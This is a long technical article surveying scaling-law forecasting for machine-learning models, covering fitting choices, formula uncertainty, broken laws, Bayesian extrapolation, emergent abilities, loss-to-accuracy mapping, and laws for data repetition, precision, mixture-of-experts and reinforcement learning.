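About 1,900 models with between 5 million and 77 million parameters were trained to test the theory. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other paired each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of data, forming a grid. Laws fitted to the grid had the lower error on held-out runs in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons, although laws fitted to the narrow set of ratios matched the runs they were fitted to more closely. The 97.3 per cent somewhat overstates the evidence,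 because the comparisons repeat the fitting procedure on the same trained models with different random seeds. They cover only 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, and the grid was better on average in 49 of them.

The advantage has not yet appeared in data from larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of runs, the grid-like subsets did better about half the time. Still, the algebra holds at any scale. A forecaster who fits a law at one ratio of tokens to parameters can use it for a larger run at that ratio, but has little basis for predicting a run at another. The team suggests splitting the runs between two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

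### Small models that nobody tuned well enough

Poor tuning can also distort the fit, because reaching the lowest loss at each size requires good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. They varied the number of hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

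Small models need a longer search than large ones because fewer hyperparameter settings work well for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of random hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger. The small models will tend to look worse than they would with good tuning, and the fitted curve will be too steep. Resampling does not remove this bias, because the same badly tuned runs go into every refit.

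Small models take little compute to tune. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues show that errors at the smallest and largest sizes affect an extrapolation more than errors in the middle, so tuning matters most at the ends of the range. Other choices mattered less than one might expect from the dispute over the 2020 law, and six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law.

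Even well-tuned small runs leave the floor, or irreducible loss, uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs each, and the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. This uncertainty affected the forecast of whether a transformer should normalise its activations before or after each layer's main computation. Fitting a separate floor for each design implied that normalising afterwards would eventually win, at sizes beyond those tested, while fitting a shared floor kept normalising beforehand ahead. Whether the floor was shared could not be checked from these runs.

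### Two formulas that agree until they leave the data

The choice of formula can matter just as much. Suppose a team's runs cover a thousandfold range of compute, and let x be the compute relative to the smallest run. Either of these formulas could describe the results:

Floor formula: L = 1.70 + x^(−0.1)

Shift formula: L = 2.70·(1/x + 0.001)^0.033

The floor formula is the usual power law with an irreducible loss. The shift formula also levels off, but much sooner. It has a form used in machine translation, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes that form among its standard candidates.

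| Compute relative to the smallest run | Floor formula | Shift formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 |
| 10 | 2.494 | 2.503 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.327 |
| 1,000 (largest run) | 2.201 | 2.199 |
| 10,000 | 2.098 | 2.156 |
| 100,000 | 2.016 | 2.150 |

Within the fitted range, the formulas differ by at most 0.01, which is half the random variation that Kaplan and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs. At 100 times the compute of the largest run, they differ by 0.13. The floor formula implies that the extra compute will lower the loss by 0.19, while the shift formula implies only 0.05. If the team bootstraps the floor formula alone, the interval will centre on about 2.02 and won't account for the possibility that the shift formula is correct.

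A forecaster who cannot choose between the two formulas can weight them equally. If run noise and uncertainty about the constants each have a standard deviation of 0.02, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the choice of formula accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance. The combined distribution has two peaks, whereas a bell curve with the same mean and spread would peak near 2.08, a loss that neither formula predicts.

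A more flexible formula that includes both may not be safer. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, tested formulas of increasing flexibility on Pythia, a public family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. They fitted each formula to the five smallest models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of three models with 2.8 billion to 12 billion. They measured loss on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, rather than pretraining loss.

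| Number of fitted constants | Average error on the fitted models | Average error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The formula with two constants has no floor, and its prediction for the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. The formula with three constants adds a floor and gave the best forecast. The formula with five constants had the closest fit but gave the worst forecast, because five model sizes are too few to determine five constants, and small measurement errors became large prediction errors. Zhao and Ren found that the formulas ranked the same way by fit on a second version of Pythia, trained on text without duplicates, and three constants again gave the best forecast. With only three held-out sizes, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the results do show that a closer fit to small runs can make a forecast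 worse.

With more data, a more flexible curve can help. Zhao and Ren also fitted 221 of the Chinchilla runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and predicted 23 larger ones. The average error was 0.79 per cent for a surface quadratic in the logarithms of N and D, and 1.34 per cent for a power law. But the quadratic surface is a poor choice for long extrapolations because it eventually reverses direction.

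### Breaks that leave no trace in the data

Some performance curves change slope partway along or even reverse direction. In double descent, for example, a model's error falls, rises and then falls again. Caballero and colleagues introduced a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, and in the notation of Lee and colleagues, it is

y = c + a·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−Δb·s)

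Here e is the location of the break. When x is far below e, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent b and floor c. When x is far above e, the exponent is b + Δb. The constant s sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

The formula also shows why a forecaster may not see a sharp break coming until the runs get close to it. Suppose s is 0.5, Δb is 0.05, and the largest run is at a hundredth of e. The term (x/e)^(1/s) is then 0.0001, and the break changes the reducible loss at that run by less than three parts in a million, which no experiment could detect. If s is 2, the break is more gradual and changes the reducible loss at the same run by about 1 per cent, which a careful team might just notice.

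*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, co-written by Caballero, extends the formula to several inputs, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula can represent effects that reverse, as when raising the learning rate helps up to a point and then hurts, or when a model overfits because it sees the same data repeatedly. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than rival formulas on its set of tasks. It also argues that including more relevant inputs can reduce uncertainty about performance but never increase it.

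That argument is correct if the forecaster knows how all the inputs relate to performance, but in practice they have to estimate the relation from a limited number of runs. With two inputs and one break, a single component of the unified formula has seven constants, two more than the whole Chinchilla formula. The Pythia results show what can happen when a formula has too many constants for the available data, so the unified formula seems best suited to teams with large and varied sets of runs.

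### Bayesian extrapolation

Bayesian methods let a forecaster consider many curves at once. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves, and give more weight to the curves that match the observed runs. The forecast is the weighted average of those curves' predictions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the traditional way to compute it, draws many sets of constants for one chosen formula and draws better-supported sets more often.

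Lee and colleagues trained a transformer, called a prior-data fitted network, to make these predictions directly. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with up to three breaks and some with rising sections. They used part of each curve as input and trained the network to assign high probability to the rest. Given real measurements, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 bins covering the possible results at a new scale.

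The baselines were ordinary fits of five formulas, MCMC versions of the same five, and an earlier network built for learning curves. The table shows the error in the logarithm of the result, where 0.03 is roughly 3 per cent, and the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a method assigns more probability density to the observed result.

| Test curves | Error: new network | Error: best alternative | Log-likelihood: new network | Log-likelihood: best alternative |
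|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 0.028 | 0.041 | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| 44 for language tasks and small language models | 0.019 | 0.022 | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| 192 for larger language models | 0.027 | 0.029 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.034 | 0.047 | 2.57 | 1.32 |

The new network has the lowest error in every row, and its clearest advantage is on double descent, which its artificial curves were designed to include. For larger language models, its error is about the same as the earlier network's. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until its curves resembled real ones. If those real curves overlap with the test curves, the comparison favours their method.

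The network's stated probabilities are also less reliable than these scores might suggest. Lee and colleagues define calibration error as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so the network's errors of 0.05 to 0.11 correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. Most of the alternatives did worse. Better calibration seems possible, because in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) the 80 per cent intervals from a network that predicts task accuracy contained 78 per cent of the results.

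Lee and colleagues also left out of the training data any breaks that could not be predicted from the points shown. If an artificial curve was falling at the last point shown, it contained no later break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a break, and that allowing for it would make the forecasts too wide to be useful. This is sensible for a general tool, but the network's probabilities therefore exclude the chance that a falling curve will later change form.

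A forecaster can add the possibility of a break by hand. Suppose the fitted law gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. The forecaster gives that curve 90 per cent of the weight and gives the other 10 per cent to a curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.15 nats. The 90 per cent interval widens slightly, from ±0.05 to ±0.06, but the 99 per cent interval widens from ±0.08 to ±0.25. The 10 per cent weight is a judgement, and the fitted runs provide little evidence for choosing it.

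### A forecast that held at 113 times the compute

Some long extrapolations succeed. Uslu and colleagues fitted their particle-physics law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five larger models and compared their losses with the law's predictions.

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 |
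| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 |

The largest error was 0.66 per cent and the average was 0.26 per cent. These percentages look better than they should because the loss hardly changed across the five models. With hindsight, a guess of 0.772 for every model would always have been within 2 per cent. A stricter comparison is with the 0.028 fall in loss from the smallest model to the largest. The average error was about 7 per cent of that fall and the largest was 19 per cent, which is still a good result so far beyond the fitted runs.

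The team measured training loss, which complicates the comparison between the fitted runs and the five larger models. The fitted runs used each jet at most once, so every example was new to the model, but the larger models made about 2.8 passes through the data. Memorisation could have lowered their training loss, although the largest model's loss was slightly higher than predicted.

The forecast succeeded even though the runs left some of the constants very uncertain. The model-size exponent had an interval of 0.14 to 0.29, and correcting for the 80 per cent subsets would roughly double its width. The floor could have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. The law was much less useful for choosing a model size. It put the best size for the full dataset at or below 100,000 parameters, smaller than any model the team had trained. The team advises against relying on the exact figure.

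Uslu and colleagues predicted a single loss for each model, with no range around it. Their results show that the curve was accurate, but not whether they could have judged its accuracy in advance.

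## From loss to performance on tasks

The forecasts described so far were mostly of loss, but people usually want to know what a future model will be able to do. A good forecast of the loss isn't enough to tell them, because the loss averages over every token and a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5, the probability the model gives to the right digit rises from 5 per cent to 61 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.0025 nats, which is an eighth of the random variation between otherwise identical runs.

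Tasks also have a scoring rule, which converts the model's outputs into a score. Some rules turn a smooth improvement in the outputs into a sudden jump in the score, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how many sudden jumps arise this way.

### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, the score on a task stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than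 guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

Scores that stay at chance as models grow can mislead even experts. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

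### A smooth probability and a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Their example is a family of models whose loss on each token of an answer, L, falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The probability of getting one token right is

p = e^(−L)

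If an answer has k tokens, and the model scores only when every token is right, its expected accuracy is

p^k = e^(−kL)

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is not true but treat it as a workable approximation. In the next table, L halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.3.

| Parameters, relative to the smallest model | L | p | Accuracy, 5-token answer | Accuracy, 10-token answer | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
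|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 37% | 1.0 |

The probability p steadily rises and the number of wrong tokens steadily falls, but accuracy on ten-token answers looks like zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the second model would almost certainly get none right, and the third would have a 16 per cent chance of getting none right.

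Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even though each answer is a single token. The model gets a question right if the correct option has the highest probability, so with two options its mark goes from zero to full when that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence*, the result of such a test is the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. The score on a whole exam will therefore jump only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same scale.

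Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models' accuracy at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump. When the team rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, the team found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately created an apparent jump in a small image-compression network. Its squared error improved smoothly, but it seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

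This helps a forecaster who can choose the metric. A forecaster who has to predict exact-match accuracy can forecast L and convert it, but any error in L is multiplied by k. If the forecast of L is 0.02 nats too high, the true accuracy will be 1.2 times the forecast for a 10-token answer and 7.4 times the forecast for a 100-token answer.

### Jumps that remain under a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They wrote that exact matching could hide gradual progress, and showed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at scales where the scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. The threshold argument explains those jumps too. They also noted that the improving loss did not let them predict the scale at which the score would start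 to rise, and changing the metric does not solve that problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence are illusions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how they screened BIG-Bench for jumps. Their emergence score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring models, calculated as the square root of the median squared step. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have a range of 85 and a typical step of 10, so their emergence score is 8.5. According to the survey, this is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

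Some jumps also persist under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots results on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam against pretraining loss. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score (a squared error of the probabilities) all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, so switching to that metric removes some jumps but not all. Knowing the loss threshold would help a forecaster, but finding it requires training a model past it.

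Chance may also decide whether a run acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared small models that had learned addition from different random seeds, testing them on problems of a different length from those in training. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The results still fell into two clusters, because some runs had learned to handle the new length and others had not. A forecast for a task like this should have two peaks, with the weight on each depending on scale. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Both results come from small models, so they show that real jumps are possible but not how common they are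 in large ones.

### Compute to loss, then loss to accuracy

One widely used method forecasts a task score in two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss from compute, or from N and D. A second curve, fitted to models that already exist, then converts loss into accuracy. The usual choice for the second curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* calls the logistic scaling law. It can be written as

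accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^((L − L₀)/w))

where L is now the average loss on a held-out text. The constant b is the score of a model that guesses, a + b is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and w sets how gradual the rise is.

An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy most near the sigmoid's midpoint, where the curve is steepest. For example, a four-option test might have b = 0.25, a = 0.65, L₀ = 1.85 and w = 0.05. For a run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the original Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 1.814 and the corrected fit predicts 1.886. The sigmoid converts these losses to accuracies of 69 per cent and 46 per cent, so a 4 per cent difference in loss produces a difference of 23 percentage points in accuracy. The same difference in loss would barely change the accuracy near chance or near the ceiling.

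The second step fails in another way when all the fitted models are weak. If L is well above L₀, the formula is approximately

accuracy ≈ b + a·e^(L₀/w)·e^(−L/w)

The data then determine the product a·e^(L₀/w), but not a and L₀ separately. In the example, halving a to 0.325 and raising L₀ to 1.885 changes the predicted accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points at any loss of 2.0 or more. But the original curve levels off at 90 per cent and the new one at 57.5 per cent. The forecaster cannot determine which is right from the weak models, however carefully they are measured.

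The second step also assumes that models with the same loss have the same accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining loss corresponds to capability even when the scale, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer changes. Lourie and colleagues, who call this perplexity-capability correspondence, stress that the pretraining data must stay the same. A laboratory that fits the sigmoid to small runs and then changes its data for the large one therefore can't rely on the old curve. The correspondence also doesn't guarantee a simple curve, because models with equal loss could have equal accuracy even on a task where accuracy first falls and then rises as loss decreases.

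### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains some early forecasts of a large model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, the largest of which used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using the run's partial results. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

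OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate from compute rather than from the loss. It grouped the problems by difficulty, and the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

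The successful prediction covered problems for which OpenAI could already estimate the pass rates of several smaller models. The method has nothing to extrapolate from on problems that small models never solve, where a sudden rise would be hardest to foresee. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders must rely on its account of when it made them.

For one task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. In one question, reproduced in lecture slides from LMU Munich, Michael can play a game with a 91 per cent chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9 per cent chance of winning 5 dollars. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

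### How many tasks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often task scores follow a regular curve. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of different sizes on several bodies of text. They called a task predictable if its score was roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, were predictable. Of the rest, nine showed no trend, seven were noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse with scale, and two had a sudden rise that fitted a sigmoid better.

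The study sorted the plots into groups without stating a numerical cutoff for how close was close enough. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model classify the same 46 plots four times. With a very strict prompt, o3 classed 3 tasks as predictable. The other attempts followed the study's own definition more closely and gave counts of 23, 24 and 30, the last two from the same prompt run twice. Despite the paper's title, the check involved no new human raters, so it shows that the definition is loose but not how much people would disagree. The strict prompt's result is also hard to take seriously, since the study had classed two of those three tasks as noisy.

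Robertson's full list of labels is more informative than the totals. Leaving out the strict prompt, the original study and the three other attempts all labelled the same 14 tasks predictable. Another 16 tasks were never labelled predictable, even with the strict prompt included, and the labels for the remaining 16 varied with the judge. This suggests that between 30 and 65 per cent of these tasks scale predictably and about a third clearly do not. Robertson suggests a fixed rule, such as an R² of at least 0.9 for the fitted curve, which would also make a forecasting question on this subject easier to resolve.

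Some of the irregularity may come from the tests. SIQA, one of the noisy tasks, had incorrect answers in a version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared results on ten tasks with those from a second research group. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

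Even the text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. When loss was measured on the C4 dataset, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached a given score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at a higher loss than models trained on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the RedPajama models reached it at a lower loss. This fits the condition on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result, because the two groups of models had different pretraining data.

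### Forecasting from models that already exist

Few researchers can afford to train a new family of models for every task they want to forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. In the scores of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks, one underlying factor, roughly general capability, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 per cent.

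Within each family of models, these factors rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differs between families. Ten times the compute raises the general factor by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.17 for Pythia. A sigmoid then converts a weighted sum of the factors into the score on a harder task. All families share the same sigmoid, so it can be fitted using models from every family.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by holding out the strongest models. They used models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how several supposedly emergent abilities would develop in stronger models, and how much those models would benefit from being prompted to reason step by step. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps. These are harder tests than leaving out runs at random.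 But the method needs the stronger model's ordinary benchmark scores as input. Forecasting an untrained model would first require predicting those scores from compute, using a line fitted to that model's family alone.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute, after any further training. Using thousands of public models, they fitted a sigmoid curve to the 98th percentile of scores on six benchmarks. They fitted the curve to models from one period, tested it on models from the next, and repeated this three times with data up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

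That is less accurate than it sounds, because if 96 per cent of models fall below the curve, 4 per cent exceed it, which is twice as many as should. Taking compute into account also improved the predictions less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a single constant that ignored compute. The later periods were only three months long, and the team tested the curves only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. The tests therefore show whether the relation is stable over time, not whether it extrapolates to larger models.

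Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end, in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Better training methods can evidently raise scores a lot at a fixed model size, and a curve fitted to last year's models can't account for methods developed since.

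*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. The network takes a new model's accuracy over the first 20 per cent of its training and the probabilities it assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the model's accuracy for the rest of the run. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws fitted separately to each task.

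The researchers tested the network on several kinds of held-out run. Some differed from the training data only in random seed, some used a dataset absent from that data, and some came from other model families with up to 12 billion parameters, including one that was not a pure transformer. In a separate test, they also withheld 13 of the tasks, and the network still predicted performance on them better than logistic laws fitted to those tasks.

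The logistic laws and the network each had an advantage in the comparison. The logistic laws used the true future loss, which removes all the error from the first step of the two-step method, but they did not use the new run's early accuracies. Those accuracies appear to be very valuable, because a version of the network with no information about loss achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement. This makes early test scores a better guide than the average loss for a developer who has already started a run, though they can't help in deciding whether to start one.

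## Scaling laws for other inputs

The Chinchilla formula counts a repeated token the same as a new one, and a 4-bit parameter the same as a 16-bit one. Several later pretraining laws keep the formula but replace the parameter count N or the token count D with an effective count adjusted for these differences. Researchers have also fitted laws for what happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, longer thinking, repeated attempts and the hours an agent spends on a task. Most of these laws predict a score that can't exceed 100 per cent, so their curves have a different shape.

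### Repeated text and text of uneven quality

Developers repeat data when they have more compute than good text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. They adjusted N in a similar way for models that are too large for the distinct data. By this formula, four passes through a text are worth 3.7 times its length in new text, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. D′ never falls as R grows, so the formula can't represent cases where more repetition makes the model worse.

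The choice is harder when text varies in quality, because a developer who favours the best documents has to repeat them more. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into six quality bands, with the best 5 per cent in the top band. In one of their recipes, the top band supplied 80 per cent of the training tokens, so the model saw each document in that band about 16 times. An 850-million-parameter model trained this way initially kept pace with one that saw the top band about ten times, but then improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

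Their law first adds up the information that a model gains from each band, and then converts the total into a loss:

I = Σ f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λR/log K))

L = 3.74·I^(−0.044)

The sum runs over the bands. For each band, M is the number of distinct tokens, R is now the average number of times each one appears in training, and f is a fitted value per token, which is higher for better text. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ is a fitted rate that depends on the model's size. When R is small, the band contributes about f·λ·M·R, so a repeated token adds about as much as a new one. When R is large, the contribution approaches f·M·log K, and further repeats add almost nothing. L is an average over five standard tests, with accuracy converted into a smoother measure, not the pretraining loss.

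Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs, training nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters with each of three recipes. They then predicted L for runs with new recipes and with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15 per cent and the largest was 0.96 per cent. An ordinary power law in compute, fitted over the same range of sizes, overestimated the performance of the larger models. The percentages are small partly because L changes little with I. With an exponent of 0.044, these average and largest errors in L correspond to errors of about 3.5 per cent and more than 20 per cent in I, respectively.

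The team also used the law to search for the best recipe for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The recipe they found took 50 per cent of its tokens from the top band, 49 per cent from the next and 1 per cent from the third, and it beat the four other recipes they tried. This test is more useful than the average error because developers would use the law to choose a recipe, but it covers only one model size.

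### Numerical precision and sparse models

Storing each number in fewer bits makes training and use cheaper but less exact. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues fitted 465 runs with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. For a model whose parameters have P bits during training, they replaced N with

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a fitted constant. Similar factors apply to the precision of the model's intermediate results. A low-precision model therefore behaves like a smaller one, and the loss of effective size grows quickly once P is close to γ.

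Reducing the precision after training instead adds a term to the loss that shrinks as P and N increase but grows as a power of D, so the loss rises more for models trained on more data. Past some amount of data, the added term grows faster than the ordinary data term falls, and extra pretraining makes the compressed model worse. A forecaster who knows only the loss before compression would wrongly predict an improvement.

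Sparse mixture-of-experts models add the number of experts as an input. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted more than 280 runs with up to 5 billion parameters in total. Their formula has the same three parts as Chinchilla's:

L = E + a·X^δ·N^(−α) + b·X^ω·D^(−β)

N counts only the active parameters, and X is an adjusted count of the experts. The exponents α and β each change linearly with log X, so exponents measured with 8 experts are wrong for a run with 64. A laboratory that adds experts as it scales up therefore needs small runs that vary X as well as N and D.

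### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a method whose results they could predict, and called it ScaleRL. Their law for the pass rate R after an amount C of RL compute is

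R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. In the largest run, B was 1.7. With that value, the model has made 2 per cent of the gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98 per cent at ten times C_mid.

That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Khatri and colleagues measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. The same was true for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000. These are real forecasts, but they reach only two or three times the compute covered by the fit, compared with 113 times for the particle-physics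 law.

Well above C_mid, the formula turns into a power law with a ceiling:

R ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B

The power law and the saturating curve differ nearer the middle of the curve, where each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. A power law can fit such steady gains only with a small exponent and a high ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the range from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100 per cent. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was 74 per cent. The saturating curve gave 64.5 per cent both times, and the model levelled off near 65 per cent. Three repeated runs of the method suggest a margin of error of about 2 points on the ceiling.

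The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In an early version of the method, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it, although progress was slower at first. Some methods never reached a ceiling because training broke down, and the team's own starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A forecaster can't predict such failures from the fitted curve and has to estimate their probability separately.

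The shape has had a mixed reception since. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that runs of an affordable length could not pin down the ceiling, and uses a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

In this version, b is the gain per unit of log compute, and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C_ref.

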